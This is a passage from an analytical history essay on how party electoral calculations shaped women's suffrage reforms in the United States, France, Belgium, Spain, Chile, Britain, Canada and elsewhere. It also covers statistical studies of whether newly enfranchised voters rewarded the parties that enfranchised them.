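By 1893 the Populists had upset the balance between Republicans and Democrats in Colorado. They had won the governorship the year before with Davis Waite, who supported women's suffrage, and Populist legislators introduced the suffrage bill. The Republicans were divided, but Frost and colleagues think that Populist gains had made them more open to suffrage. The House passed the bill by 34 votes to 27, or about 56 per cent, so it would have failed if it had needed two-thirds.

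According to Frost and colleagues, the Populists supported women's suffrage both because their party stood for equal rights and as a way to enlarge its loyal electorate. However, the party had little firm evidence that women would be loyal. Women's participation in the Farmers' Alliance and the Populist Party might have encouraged its leaders, but these participants were hardly typical of women in the state.

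The legislature's vote only referred the question to Colorado's male voters. The suffragists began the campaign with $25. They set up about sixty local branches, canvassed door to door, and sent postcards asking newspaper editors to pledge their support. They also urged women to vote in school elections, which they could already do. In May 1893, a few months before the referendum, Ione Hanna won a seat on a Denver school board, largely through women's votes. Her election countered the objection that women did not want to vote, but it did not show whether they preferred Populists or Republicans.

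By then, Colorado's suffragists had support from temperance workers, unions, farmers' groups, journalists, and both white and Black women's clubs. They called themselves non-partisan but knew that their support lay mainly among Populists and Republicans. Susan B. Anthony, the best-known national leader, doubted that they would win and stayed away. A historian quoted in MSU Denver's *Colorado's legacy of women's suffrage* thinks her absence probably helped, because her arrival would have warned opponents that the measure might pass. A visible movement helps a sympathetic party judge what women want, but it also informs opponents such as saloon-keepers.

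The economy collapsed during the campaign, as silver mines closed, banks failed and a quarter of the workforce lost their jobs. Frost and colleagues argue that this made men more willing to try alternatives to ordinary politics. The City of Fort Collins gives another reason for the result, which is that many white men saw white women's votes as a counterweight to immigrants' votes. This was also electoral calculation, but by voters thinking of a racial or national group rather than a particular party.

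On 7 November the measure passed by 35,798 votes to 29,551, according to News From The States, a news service. Counties that had voted Populist supplied nearly all of the majority. This supports McConnaughy's view that existing voters' wishes mattered, but the same result would also be expected if Populist voters hoped women would help their party, and county totals cannot distinguish between the two motives.

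### Referendums

Colorado was the first state to give women the vote by referendum, and such victories were rare. Frost and colleagues count 480 campaigns in the nineteenth century to put women's suffrage on state ballots. Only seventeen led to a referendum, and only two of those passed, first in Colorado and then in Idaho in 1896.

A referendum makes it very difficult for one party to extend the vote for its own benefit. Suppose a party has the support of 55 per cent of the men in a state and proposes to enfranchise women. If everyone votes and all the other parties' supporters vote no, the measure needs 91 per cent of the party's own voters. Party leaders could seldom expect such unity on a question that divided families and churches. They needed votes from men in other parties, who were unlikely to support a measure plainly intended to defeat them.

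Leaders could sabotage a referendum more easily than they could win one, and legislators could vote to hold a referendum while counting on voters to reject suffrage. A close contest for seats might therefore encourage symbolic support for suffrage as well as actual reform, which complicates any study that explains reform by conditions in the legislature.

Unless a state had a clause like Colorado's, full suffrage usually required both a state constitutional amendment and a referendum. Suffragists could avoid a referendum by accepting a more limited vote, as in Illinois, or by seeking a federal amendment, which state legislatures ratify. Congress had turned to a federal amendment in 1869, when Northern referendums on Black suffrage kept failing.

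### New York in 1917

In New York, an amendment had to pass two successive legislatures before it reached the voters. A Democratic-controlled legislature approved women's suffrage in 1913, and a Republican-controlled one approved it again in 1915. Neither party was trying to enfranchise its supporters against the other's opposition. In November 1915, the state's men rejected suffrage by about 748,000 votes to 553,000.

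The suffragists already had the kind of organisation that Teele describes. In 1909 Carrie Chapman Catt, who had campaigned in Colorado, founded the Woman Suffrage Party, which she modelled on the political machines, with a leader in each assembly district and captains in the precincts within it. After the defeat, the suffragists persuaded the legislature to start again. Republican majorities approved the amendment in 1916 and 1917, and volunteers collected the signatures of more than a million women who said they wanted to vote.

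In New York City, the suffragists also had to deal with Tammany Hall, the Democratic machine. Machines had reason to dislike women's suffrage because they already knew how to win with male voters. In 1917, however, Tammany took no side and let its members vote as they liked. Several of its leaders had wives or daughters in the suffrage movement. Tammany may also have concluded that women would soon win the vote and that offending them would be foolish. This would be a defensive calculation about future elections that did not require confidence that women would vote Democratic.

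| Majority for or against women's suffrage | 1915 | 1917 |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | 83,000 against | 104,000 for |
| Rest of the state | 112,000 against | 2,000 against |
| Whole state | 195,000 against | 102,000 for |

Tammany's influence alone cannot explain the 1917 result. New York City provided the majority, but the rest of the state, where Tammany had little influence, also moved by about 111,000 votes towards suffrage. Something else must have changed many men's minds there. The country had entered the First World War in April, and the suffragists had spent two more years canvassing.

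The Socialists may also have mattered in New York City. They had long supported women's suffrage, and their candidate for mayor received about 145,000 votes on the day of the 1917 suffrage referendum. This was more than the city's majority for suffrage, but many Socialists would have voted for suffrage in the failed 1915 referendum too. Their strength also gave Tammany a reason not to antagonise working-class voters who might leave it.

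New York had forty-three seats in the House of Representatives, more than any other state. Whatever their views on women's suffrage elsewhere, its congressmen would now have women among their voters.

### The Nineteenth Amendment

The federal amendment would bar states from denying anyone the vote because of sex. It needed approval by two-thirds of each chamber of Congress and then by the legislatures of thirty-six of the forty-eight states. The House rejected it in January 1915 by 204 votes to 174. In January 1918, two months after the New York referendum, the House approved it by 274 votes to 136, the minimum for a two-thirds majority.

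| Vote on the amendment | Republicans for–against | Democrats for–against |
|---|---|---|
| House, January 1918 | 165–33 | 104–102 |
| House, May 1919 | 200–19 | 102–70 |
| Senate, June 1919 | 36–8 | 20–17 |

Republicans were much more united than Democrats, but they could not have passed the amendment alone in any of these votes. In the Senate in June 1919, for example, the amendment needed 54 votes and only 36 Republicans supported it. In McConnaughy's terms, neither party had the capacity for strategic enfranchisement. Each party could still try to get credit for the reform or avoid blame for stopping it. By 1916 both had endorsed women's suffrage in their national platforms, though only by state action.

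Congress also differed from the state legislatures because women already voted for some of its members. Arnsbarger (2023) counts fifteen states that had given women full suffrage by the end of the First World War. A senator from one of those states risked losing women's votes if he opposed the amendment, and supporting it would not enlarge his own electorate. As more states enfranchised women, more members of Congress were in this position.

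After the suffrage amendment fell two votes short in the Senate in October 1918, suffragists campaigned against four of its opponents. Two lost their seats in November, a Republican in Massachusetts and a Democrat in Delaware. The campaign may not have decided either race, and women in those states could not yet vote in Senate elections. But the defeats gave other senators a reason to worry about male voters who sympathised with the movement.

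The war is a rival explanation for the change in Congress. Arnsbarger uses the timing of two House votes on the amendment, in 1915 and 1918, to study whether women's war work increased support for it. Between those votes, however, the country entered the war, New York gave women the vote, and voters replaced some members of the House, so comparing national totals cannot separate these influences.

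Most of the Democratic opposition to the Nineteenth Amendment came from the South, where the party had disenfranchised Black voters and had little reason to seek new voters. The amendment closely followed the wording of the Fifteenth, which barred racial restrictions on voting, and likewise gave Congress the power to enforce its terms. In 1919 Senator Ellison Smith of South Carolina told his colleagues that any Southerner who voted for the new amendment would in effect be ratifying the Fifteenth.

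The number of Black women does not fully explain Southern Democrats' fear of their votes. Suppose a state has 60,000 white men and 40,000 Black men, and its election laws stop nearly all the Black men from voting. If women get the vote and the same laws apply to them, almost all the new voters will be white. Black women could threaten the Democrats only if those laws failed, and party leaders had reason to worry that federal officials might now enforce both the Fifteenth and Nineteenth Amendments. Republicans had proposed federal supervision of Southern elections as recently as 1890.

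Two proposals in the Senate support the view that Southerners resisted the suffrage amendment partly because they feared Black women's votes. One Southern senator wanted the amendment to protect only white women, and another wanted to leave its enforcement to the states. Either change would have let white women vote without much danger to the Democrats' control. The Senate rejected both. Some Southerners also resisted because they believed that women of any race belonged at home, but fear of Black women's votes explains why they cared so much about the enforcement clause.

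The amendment then went to the state legislatures, so suffragists did not have to win another round of referendums. Tennessee became the thirty-sixth state to ratify it, in August 1920. Only two other former Confederate states, Texas and Arkansas, had done so by then. Both parties' presidential candidates had urged Tennessee to act, with the election less than three months away. The Southern Democrats lost the vote on the amendment but kept most of their election laws. Moehling and Thomasson note that state barriers continued to limit Black women's ability to vote until the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

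## Women's suffrage where parties expected women to vote conservative

In countries with a powerful Catholic Church, most politicians expected women to take their priests' advice and vote for Catholic or conservative parties, regardless of how their husbands voted. American politicians, by contrast, could seldom predict which party women would support.

The belief that women would vote conservative gave parties reasons to act against their own principles. Anticlerical parties of the left and centre, which had often argued for equal rights, had a reason to keep women from voting, while parties that defended the Church and the traditional family had a reason to enfranchise them.

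### The French Senate

On 20 May 1919 the French Chamber of Deputies, where the left had a majority, passed a bill letting women vote and stand for office in all elections. *Entre principes et pragmatisme* (Verjus, 2000) gives the vote as 344 to 97, while the Assemblée nationale's *Les « suffragettes » à la conquête des droits politiques* gives it as 329 to 95. The next day Émile Combes, who led the largest group in the Senate, told its members to reject the bill. Most of them were Radicals, whose secular party had built its identity on fighting the Church's political influence.

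The Senate sent the bill to a committee that rarely met and consisted mostly of opponents. Alexandre Bérard wrote the committee's report in 1919, but the Senate did not debate it until November 1922. *Rene Hery portrait dun antisuffragiste* (2022) describes this strategy as opposition through inaction. On 21 November, senators voted 156 to 134 against considering the bill's articles. More than 60 per cent of the left voted against considering them, while 70 per cent of conservatives voted in favour.

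Bérard warned that the war had left France with 1.7 to 1.8 million more women than men, and that women could overwhelm the male vote. This surplus alone mattered little to the Radicals, who were in danger only if women voted heavily against them. If 10 million men and 11.8 million women voted, a party supported by 55 per cent of the men would need about 46 per cent of the women for a majority, compared with 45 per cent if equal numbers of men and women voted.

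Jean Philip, a Radical senator, had lost an election to the Chamber in 1919 and blamed women for turning men against him, although women could not vote. He accepted women's suffrage in principle but proposed a restricted version. In the debate he compared the Republic to a boat that inexperienced swimmers might capsize. He also suggested letting women vote only for the Chamber at first, so that the deputies who had approved the reform could try it on themselves, like doctors testing a new serum.

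Jules Jeanneney, another senator, had let women vote in a village poll on moving the date of a saint's festival. The priest told his parishioners that the change would offend the saint, and the women voted against it as a bloc. Jeanneney later told the feminist Louise Weiss that women's suffrage was just in principle but that he opposed it. As president of the Senate from 1932, he kept it off the agenda. The village poll was weak evidence of how women would vote in national elections, because a priest had more authority over a saint's day than over taxes or foreign policy.

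Verjus argues that electoral fear caused the Senate's refusal and that senators' contempt for women mainly served to justify it. Senators joked about women's ignorance and love of fashion but became serious when they discussed how women would vote. Many supporters of suffrage also expected women to vote conservative. Deputies in 1919 had also spoken of women as a group with its own interests, but they argued for reform on that basis. The deputy Louis Andrieux said that in a democracy people who do not vote do not count. The belief that women were politically different from men therefore cannot by itself explain why the two chambers reached opposite decisions.

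The deputies may have voted for the bill because they knew the Senate would stop it. Opponents said so at the time, and the historians Steven Hause and Anne Kenney later defended this view. They counted twelve senators who had supported the bill as deputies in 1919, seven of whom opposed it in 1922. Verjus found in the records 58 senators who had voted on the bill as deputies. Only seven of them had switched from support to opposition, and about three-quarters had voted the same way both times.

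This is good evidence against the idea that many deputies voted for reform only because they expected the Senate to block it, but it covers only deputies who moved to the Senate. The others never had to vote on the question without the Senate there to block the bill. A deputy could sincerely favour reform and still find it easier to support because the Senate would bear the responsibility.

Deputies voted for women's suffrage six times under France's Third Republic, which lasted until 1940, but the Senate blocked every bill. A Senate report rejected the latest proposals in 1927, and another debate followed in 1932. *Women Voters*, a newspaper report from July that year, describes some senators predicting that women would help the clergy destroy the Republic's liberties. Others expected revolutionary demagogues to win women's votes, or pointed out that American women had supported prohibition,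 an alarming example for a wine-exporting country. These forecasts could not all be right, and some senators probably chose whichever one supported a position they already held.

General de Gaulle gave French women the vote by ordinance in 1944, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Plaquette Droit des femmes*. He headed a provisional government, so the Senate could no longer block the reform.

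### Belgium's bargain

Belgian Catholics had governed without a break since before 1893, when Belgium gave all adult men the vote. Men with enough property or education had two or three votes each, which helped the Catholics keep their majority. According to Canon van Vlaanderen's *Bloodbath in Leuven*, from 1912 Catholic politicians realised they could not hold off equal male suffrage much longer and hoped women's votes would help them. Some also supported women's suffrage from conviction.

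The Catholics' opponents had expected women's suffrage to put them at a disadvantage. The socialist Belgian Workers' Party dropped its demand for women's suffrage in 1902, when it allied with the Liberals against the Catholics, according to Discri's *Droit de vote des etrangers*. It still supported votes for women in principle.

In November 1918 King Albert promised equal suffrage for all men. The Catholics had 99 seats in the Chamber, the Liberals 45 and the socialists 40, but the new government needed all three parties. Sénat de Belgique's *1918* (2019), a history of the reform, reports that the Liberals made excluding women from the vote a condition of joining. Many Catholics replied that if parliament abandoned the old rules for men, it should enfranchise women too.

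*L’avènement du suffrage universel masculin il y a un siècle* (Bouhon, 2021) quotes the debates of March and April 1919. The conservative Catholic Charles Woeste argued that parliament could no longer exclude women once it treated the vote as a right of every human being. His colleague Segers said the bill would abolish every privilege except an "aristocracy of sex". The socialist Jules Destrée said he would support gradual steps towards women's suffrage but not a manoeuvre for party advantage.

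Another Catholic, Michel Levie, was unusually frank in saying that women were more open to religious influence than many men, that the left feared they would strengthen the Catholics, and that there was "nothing else in this debate". Each side mocked the other's change of position. The socialist Léon Troclet recalled that a Catholic opponent had claimed ten years earlier that God wanted women kept out of politics. A Catholic deputy compared Troclet to a man who keeps declaring his love for his fiancée but always postpones the wedding.

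On the morning of 10 April, the interior minister warned Catholic members that the king would dissolve parliament and introduce universal male suffrage by decree if they rejected the bill. Party representatives reached a compromise that afternoon. For the coming parliamentary election, it gave the vote to widows of soldiers who had died in the war and of civilians whom the Germans had shot, provided they had not remarried. If there was no widow, the man's widowed mother could vote instead. Women whom the occupiers had imprisoned for patriotic acts also qualified.

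The socialists agreed to let all women vote in the next municipal elections, and the Liberals got proportional representation for those elections. All 166 deputies present approved the bill. The unanimous vote is weak evidence of what the deputies wanted, because a few days earlier the women's suffrage question had threatened to bring down the government.

The parties could agree on war widows because there were few of them and a vote against them would have looked ungrateful. Many of these women also voted in place of a dead man, so admitting them did not require parliament to recognise an equal right for women in general. The municipal vote went much further, but it did not put control of the national government at risk.

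In July 1921, the Chamber voted 84 to 75, with five abstentions, to reject a Catholic proposal to extend women's suffrage to provincial elections (Carlier 1921, *Projet de loi concernant la formation de la liste des électeurs*). The revised constitution of 1921 allowed parliament to give women the national vote by ordinary law, but only with a two-thirds majority. The Catholics could not reach that majority without votes from parties that expected to lose from the reform. Women got the parliamentary vote in 1948 and first used it in 1949.

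### Campoamor and Kent

Spain became a republic in April 1931. The provisional government let women stand for the parliament that would write the constitution, but not vote for it. Two of the women elected, Clara Campoamor and Victoria Kent, were republican lawyers who favoured equal rights, but they took opposite sides when the parliament debated women's suffrage on 1 October.

Kent asked her colleagues to postpone women's suffrage. She said her objection concerned the Republic's safety and had nothing to do with women's abilities. If all Spanish women were factory workers or had been to university, she would have asked for their right to vote herself. But she thought most needed a few years to see what the Republic could do for them and their children, and she was willing to give up an ideal for the time being to protect the Republic.

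Campoamor replied that a republic could not claim to represent the people while excluding half of them. She argued that women would learn to use their freedom by exercising it, as men had. She also warned that exclusion could turn women against the Republic, leading conservative women to put their hopes in a dictatorship and progressive women in communism. Lawrimore and Denisenko's model of resentment includes the same danger.

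Campoamor belonged to the Radical Party, a centrist republican party, but most of its deputies disagreed with her. One of them, Rafael Guerra del Río, had proposed leaving women's suffrage to ordinary electoral law, so that parliament could withdraw the vote if women supported the priests and the reactionaries. The proposal failed, but it is unusually clear evidence of partisan calculation.

Parliament approved equal suffrage by 161 votes to 121. Most of the socialists who voted supported it, along with the Catholic right and some smaller republican groups. Most Radicals and Kent's own Radical Socialists opposed it. Of the 470 deputies, 188 did not vote. The socialist leader Indalecio Prieto, who had tried to persuade his party's deputies to stay away, called the result a stab in the back for the Republic.

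Electoral calculation explains why the Radicals opposed the reform and perhaps why the right supported it. It does not easily explain why the socialists, whose votes were essential, supported it too. More than eighty of them voted in favor, although some socialists shared Kent's fear. They may have expected working-class women to join them eventually, but their party had also long supported equal rights. That seems a better explanation, since they had no need to pass the reform before the next election.

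In December, opponents tried again to delay women's suffrage and lost by 131 votes to 127. By then, many Catholic deputies, some of whom had supported the reform, had left the chamber in protest at the constitution's religious clauses. Women voted in the 1933 general election, and many republicans blamed them when the right won.

### Chile's Conservatives

Chile's Conservatives supported wider male suffrage in the 1870s partly because they expected many rural men to vote for them. They had similar reasons to favour votes for women. Teele reports a belief that women who could not yet vote were a "feminine reserve" for the Catholic Church.

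In Chile, the argument for women's suffrage began among Catholics. In 1865 the Conservative politician Abdón Cifuentes defended it in a speech, and the women of a Catholic newspaper, *El Eco*, wrote that they had time and money to devote to Chile's happiness, as *Conquered or Granted?* records. In 1875, the year after the literacy reform became law, some women tried to register. The law used the word *ciudadano* (citizen), a masculine noun that applied to both sexes under the civil code, but officials turned the women away. In 1884 a parliament with an anticlerical majority amended the electoral law to exclude women explicitly.

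Secular feminists who wanted the vote in principle could share the anticlerical parties' fear that women would vote conservative. In 1922 Amanda Labarca, a leading Chilean feminist, asked in a letter whether women's votes would help the country's liberal development or delay it by strengthening "the clerical-conservative party". A historian whom Teele cites attributes the slow pace of the Chilean movement to Labarca's doubts.

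The Conservatives were also slow to act. Their deputy Luis Undurraga introduced a suffrage bill in 1917, more than fifty years after Cifuentes's speech, and it failed. The party often shared power in those years but never had enough to pass the reform alone, and many of its members still thought women belonged at home. The electoral motive seems to have made Conservatives more willing to support women's suffrage without making it a priority.

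Chilean women got the municipal vote in 1934, under a government that the Conservatives supported. The Conservatives had been the first party to see an advantage in women's suffrage, but they were not in charge when women got the national vote in 1949. That law passed under Gabriel González Videla, a president from the anticlerical Radical Party, and by then senators from most parties had signed the bill.

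### Choosing which women to admit

A party that fears women's votes in general may still welcome the votes of some women. Teele argues that this explains why many early reforms set stricter conditions for women than for men. Conservatives who could no longer prevent reform would agree to it only if the rules excluded the women most likely to oppose them.

Whether women's suffrage helps a conservative party depends on which women the law enfranchises. Suppose 450 of a district's 1,000 male voters support the conservatives. If 500 propertied women get the vote and 60 per cent of them vote conservative, the party's share will rise from 45 to 50 per cent. If 500 poorer women also get the vote and only 30 per cent of them vote conservative, the share will fall back to 45 per cent.

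Norway gave all men the vote in 1898, but in 1907 it extended the vote only to women who paid tax on a minimum income or whose husbands did. Parliament passed the law by 96 votes to 25. The Conservatives had earlier seen a limited women's vote in local elections as a counterweight to the poorer men who had just gained the vote. Liberals who wanted universal suffrage could accept the law as a first step, and Norway dropped the income test in 1913.

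Robert Borden's Conservative government in Canada faced an election over conscription when it passed the Wartime Elections Act in September 1917. The act gave the vote to the wives, widows, mothers, sisters and daughters of men who had served overseas. These women had an obvious reason to support conscription, since it would send their relatives reinforcements. The act also took the vote from most citizens who had come from enemy countries and naturalised since 1902, many of whom the Conservatives expected to vote Liberal.

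The minister Arthur Meighen had proposed a similar exchange to Borden in October 1916, writing that moving the franchise from men of doubtful loyalty to "our patriotic women" would be "a splendid stroke". The proposal is clear evidence of strategic enfranchisement. The government, which some Liberals had by then joined, won a large majority in December 1917.

In 1917 the Canadian government gave the federal vote to soldiers' female relatives, and in 1918 it extended the vote to most other women. Teele thinks the Conservatives wanted credit for a reform they knew was coming. This explanation fits the 1918 law better than the 1917 one. Several provinces had already enfranchised women by 1917, so general women's suffrage probably was coming, but a government that only wanted credit for it would not have started with soldiers' relatives alone.

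### Britain in 1918 and 1928

Long before the First World War, British Liberals worried that a partial reform would help the Conservatives. Several bills would have given the vote to women householders, most of whom were widows or single women because the law usually counted the husband as the householder. In September 1911 the Liberal minister David Lloyd George wrote to his party's chief whip that such a bill would add hundreds of thousands of votes to the Conservatives. He wanted the party either to support votes for working men's wives as well or to refuse women's suffrage altogether.

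Limited women's suffrage was the reform with the best chance of passing, but it divided both parties. Many Liberal MPs supported votes for women, although their party had reason to fear the limited version. Some Conservative leaders liked that version, but many of their MPs opposed any votes for women.

Parliament had to revise the voting rules because soldiers serving abroad in the war had lost their residence qualification. A cross-party conference under the Speaker of the House of Commons recommended votes for women above a certain age who either qualified as local government voters or were married to men who did. Parliament set the age at thirty. Men could vote at twenty-one, or at nineteen if they had served in the war. Bouhon notes that the property rules also excluded some single women who were old enough.

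| Version | Women who would get the vote | Main party concern |
|---|---|---|
| Bills before the war | Women householders, mostly widows and single women | Liberals expected Conservative gains |
| 1918 | Women over thirty who met a local property qualification or whose husbands did | All parties could accept older, mostly married women |
| 1928 | Women over twenty-one on the same terms as men | Some Conservatives expected Labour gains |

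Including wives answered Lloyd George's objection because it brought in millions of working-class women. Labour wanted the vote for all adults but accepted the compromise as the most it could get. Conservatives could hope that married women over thirty would be more cautious than the young single women who worked in munitions factories. But these hopes were about broad groups of women, and the parties had much less evidence for them than Meighen had when he guessed how soldiers' wives would vote on conscription.

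The age limit also kept women in the minority. About 8.4 million women got the vote, alongside nearly 13 million men. Equal voting terms would have made women the majority of voters, because Britain had more women than men even before the war killed hundreds of thousands of soldiers. Politicians in every party disliked this prospect, so the limit cannot have been purely partisan.

The Commons approved the women's clause in June 1917 by 385 votes to 55. In the Lords, Lord Curzon, a Conservative minister who led the main anti-suffrage organisation, said he still opposed the reform but advised peers not to fight the Commons over it. The clause then passed by 134 votes to 71. Curzon's advice had little to do with which party women would support. Conservatives were also more worried about another part of the bill, which added more than five million men to the electorate.

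By the late 1920s the Conservatives had a large majority in the Commons and a stronger reason to leave the law unchanged, because many of the women still without the vote were young and worked for wages. Winston Churchill, then a Conservative minister, and Lord Birkenhead argued against equal suffrage in cabinet, and others in the party feared that young women in industrial districts would vote Labour. The *Daily Mail* campaigned against what it called the "flapper vote". Labour had backed equal suffrage for years and expected to benefit from younger working-class voters.

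Stanley Baldwin's Conservative government nevertheless passed the reform in 1928. It added about five million women to the register and made women a majority of the electorate. MPs backed the bill by 387 votes to 10 in its main Commons vote.

This is close to being evidence against partisan calculation, since a party with a safe majority passed a law that some of its own leaders expected would lose it seats. But Baldwin had promised equal political rights during the 1924 election, and his home secretary repeated the commitment in parliament. Breaking the promise could have angered women who could already vote, and Labour would have carried the reform at the first opportunity. The Conservatives also had a large women's organisation that could try to win over the new voters. The party may have decided that it had more to lose by refusing than by giving the vote to people whose support it doubted.

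### A quick reversal in Quebec

Women in Quebec could vote in federal elections from 1918 but not in provincial ones. The provincial legislature rejected suffrage bills more than a dozen times, mostly under Liberal governments. Catholic bishops there generally opposed women's suffrage, despite the belief that women followed the Church.

The Quebec Liberals lost power in 1936 and adopted women's suffrage at a party convention in 1938, where the suffragist Thérèse Casgrain was a delegate. Their leader, Adélard Godbout, had previously voted against it. They won the election of October 1939, and in April 1940 Godbout's government got the reform through the lower house by 67 votes to 9, despite public opposition from Cardinal Villeneuve of Quebec.

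Teele gives the Quebec Liberals of 1939 as an example of a vulnerable party that hoped to win with women's votes. Only men could vote in the 1939 election, however, and women could not vote for the Liberals until the next one, in 1944, which complicates this explanation. The promise of suffrage might still have brought the party campaign workers or, as McConnaughy would expect, votes from men who favoured reform. The change of government between the two sessions also explains much of the legislature's apparent change of mind.

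### Left, centre and right in thirty-two countries

Teele looked up who was in power when thirty-two countries in Europe, Latin America and Central Asia gave women the vote. The leaders were divided almost evenly between left, centre and right. In Latin America, where reform generally came later, seven of the twelve leaders for whom she has information were on the left.

These figures are good evidence that women's suffrage was not always a left-wing reform that conservatives resisted, and they fit Teele's electoral argument. But a government's place on the political spectrum does not show what it expected. A conservative leader might have hoped to win women's votes, wanted to control the terms of a reform that was coming anyway, or believed that women had a right to vote.

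The count also does not show, as Teele claims it does, that conservatives were as likely as other leaders to preside over reform, because it ignores how long each side governed. Suppose that, in the years before women got the vote, conservatives governed for a total of 600 years across all the countries and the left for 200. If each side passed ten reforms, the left would have passed one for every 20 years in office and conservatives one for every 60, so the left would have been three times as likely to pass a reform in any given year in office.

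Classifying each government under a single label also obscures who supported the law. Britain's 1918 reform passed under Lloyd George, a Liberal prime minister whose coalition depended on Conservative votes. Chile's passed under a Radical president, but Conservatives had proposed it decades earlier. The count covers only successful reforms and only the year they passed, so it leaves out refusals such as the French Senate's, where the effect of party forecasts is easiest to see.

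## Whether the new voters rewarded the parties that enfranchised them

The British Conservatives lost the first general election after the Reform Act of 1867 and won the second. In 1868 the Liberals won 387 seats and the Conservatives 271. In 1874 the Conservatives won 350, the Liberals 242 and the Home Rule League, which wanted a parliament for Ireland, 60.

The Liberal victory in 1868 is weak evidence that the new voters rebuffed the Conservatives, because the Liberals had already won by 369 seats to 289 in 1865, under the old franchise. They gained only eighteen seats in 1868, winning nine more in Scotland, eight more in Ireland, five more in Wales and three more in the universities, but seven fewer in England, which had nine fewer seats to fill. New voters can hardly explain the gains in Ireland, where a separate Reform Act had barely enlarged the electorate and the future of the established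 Protestant Church was a dominant issue in the campaign.

The Conservatives won the 1874 election with 1,091,708 votes to the Liberals' 1,281,159. More than a hundred Conservative candidates had no opponent, so nobody voted in those contests and the national total understates the party's support. The Liberals also lost 56 of their 66 Irish seats as the Home Rulers won 60.

### Boroughs with many new voters and boroughs with few

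Berlinski and Dewan (2010), in *Did the Extension of the Franchise Increase the Liberal Vote*, asked whether Liberal support grew most where the Act had enfranchised the most people. They studied 113 boroughs that kept the same boundaries and number of seats from 1865 to 1868. The number of registered voters in these boroughs more than doubled on average, but it hardly changed in some and grew about sevenfold in others.

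Suppose the Liberal vote rises by three percentage points both in a borough with almost no new voters and in one where the electorate has doubled. The Liberals have become more popular, but there is no sign that the new voters preferred them. If their vote instead rises by nine points in the second borough, the extra six points are evidence that the new voters did prefer them.

Berlinski and Dewan found almost no such difference. Where the electorate doubled, the Liberals' vote share was about 4 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been and their seat share about 4 per cent lower, but neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero.

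They also made a second set of estimates, because the electoral registers were imperfect and officials might have registered fewer people where the Liberals were gaining. For these, they used each borough's number of voters in 1832 and its population in 1861 to predict how much its electorate would grow.

| Effect of doubling a borough's electorate | Main estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
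| Liberal share of the vote | 4% higher (could be chance) | 15% higher (could be chance) |
| Candidates per seat | 29% higher | 45% higher |
| Share of seats without a contest | 22% lower | 63% lower |
| Share of seats where the sitting member stood again | 21% lower | 68% lower |

The Act therefore had a clear effect on competition. The extra candidates in 1868 were Liberals, and most of the sitting members who did not stand again were also Liberals.

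Berlinski and Dewan conclude that the Liberal victory had nothing to do with the wider franchise, and the published version, *The Political Consequences of Franchise Extension* (2011), also reports no evidence that the reform affected Liberal support. The first conclusion is too strong, because the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a 15 per cent rise in the Liberal vote, which would be a large effect. The method also cannot detect any effect that was the same in every borough. If the Act had made the Conservatives more popular everywhere, for example, that gain would only have reduced the national swing to the Liberals.

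Even so, the study weakens two common claims. The Liberals did not clearly do better where more people gained the vote, although Acemoglu and Robinson thought that enfranchising so many people in the boroughs effectively ensured a Conservative defeat. The Conservatives did not clearly do better there either, although they should have if Disraeli was right that most people sympathised with them.

### Estimating votes that nobody recorded

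British voters declared their choices in public until 1872, and printed poll books recorded who had voted for whom. Under a secret ballot, historians usually have only the vote totals for each district. These totals are easy to misread, as an imaginary pair of towns shows.

| | Men who voted for the party | Women who voted for the party | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 270 of 600 (45%) | 130 of 400 (32.5%) | 400 of 1,000 |
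| Second town | 300 of 400 (75%) | 300 of 600 (50%) | 600 of 1,000 |

Women supported the party less than men did in both towns. The party still did better in the town with more women. That town liked the party more, perhaps because it was richer or more religious. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that women preferred the party, a mistake statisticians call the ecological fallacy.

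District totals set some limits on how women could have voted. If a party wins 800 of 1,000 votes in a town where half the voters are women, at least 300 of the 500 women, or 60 per cent, must have supported it, even if every man did. But if it wins 500 votes, its support among women could have been anything from zero to 100 per cent.

Researchers can narrow the range by comparing the same places before and after a reform, as Berlinski and Dewan did. This removes the effect of permanent differences between places, such as wealth or religion, provided that places with many new voters and places with few would otherwise have changed in the same way. The method is harder to apply to women than to workers because women were close to half the population almost everywhere.

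### American women in 1920

In August 1920, the month the Nineteenth Amendment became law, the Baltimore Sun interviewed politicians and professionals in Maryland. Some expected women to help the Democrats or end machine politics, while others doubted that much would change.

*The Electoral Impact of Newly Enfranchised Groups* (Morgan-Collins 2021) covers states where women first voted for Congress in 1920. It compares how the vote for sitting House members changed between 1918 and 1920 in counties where women were a larger or smaller share of adults. That share was between 45 and 50 per cent in most counties, with a full range of 33 to 55 per cent. The study also scores each member by the share of progressive bills he had supported, such as those on child labour, clean water and working conditions.

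In roughly the third of states where the main suffrage organisation had the most members per head, conservatives of both parties lost votes in counties with more women. A member whose progressive score was twelve points below average did about 2.2 points worse in a county with ten percentage points more women. In the other states, the number of women made no detectable difference. Progressive members did not gain from women's votes in either group of states.

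This implies a surprisingly wide gap between men and women. If ten women replace ten men in every hundred voters, the member loses 2.2 votes only if women's support for him is about 22 points lower than men's. Small errors in comparing similar counties could exaggerate the gap. Morgan-Collins also tried several ways of separating states with strong movements from the rest and used the first that gave a substantial and statistically significant result, which makes it more likely that the pattern is due to chance.

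Two checks make the finding more believable. No similar pattern appeared in elections where women had not just gained the vote. Illinois, which let women vote for president from 1913, counted women's ballots separately, so Morgan-Collins could examine men's votes on their own and found that men had not changed their behaviour in counties with more women.

The finding is about policy more than party. An earlier paper, *Votes for and by Women* (Morgan-Collins 2015), found that Republicans gained more in 1920 in counties with more women, except in the Black Belt, the part of the South with a large Black population. But other researchers estimate that men and women split between the parties in similar proportions nationally, so a party manager who expected women to vote as a bloc for either party would have been wrong. Few seats changed hands, and in the states with strong movements only five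 sitting members in competitive races lost.

### Women's votes in Britain and Spain

The evidence on British women is much weaker. Parliament enfranchised more than five million men in 1918 along with the women, so a change in a party's vote could have come from either group. According to History & Policy's *Why did only some women get the vote in 1918*, the property rules excluded many working-class women, including live-in servants and lodgers. If the women who could vote leaned Conservative, this may have been partly because the law excluded many women who would have voted Labour.

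All the main parties competed for women's votes after 1918. History Matters (2015), discussing the historian David Thackeray's research on election addresses, describes the parties' appeals as traditional and suggests they help explain the Conservatives' success between the wars. Election addresses are evidence of what candidates thought women wanted, but women may have voted for other reasons.

The Conservatives lost the 1929 election, the first after they gave women equal voting rights. They won 260 seats to Labour's 287, despite receiving slightly more votes. Some Conservatives had predicted that young women would vote Labour, but high unemployment and the party's more than four years in office may also have contributed to the defeat. The new voters' ballots were not counted separately, so nobody can say whether the Conservatives would have won under the old rules.

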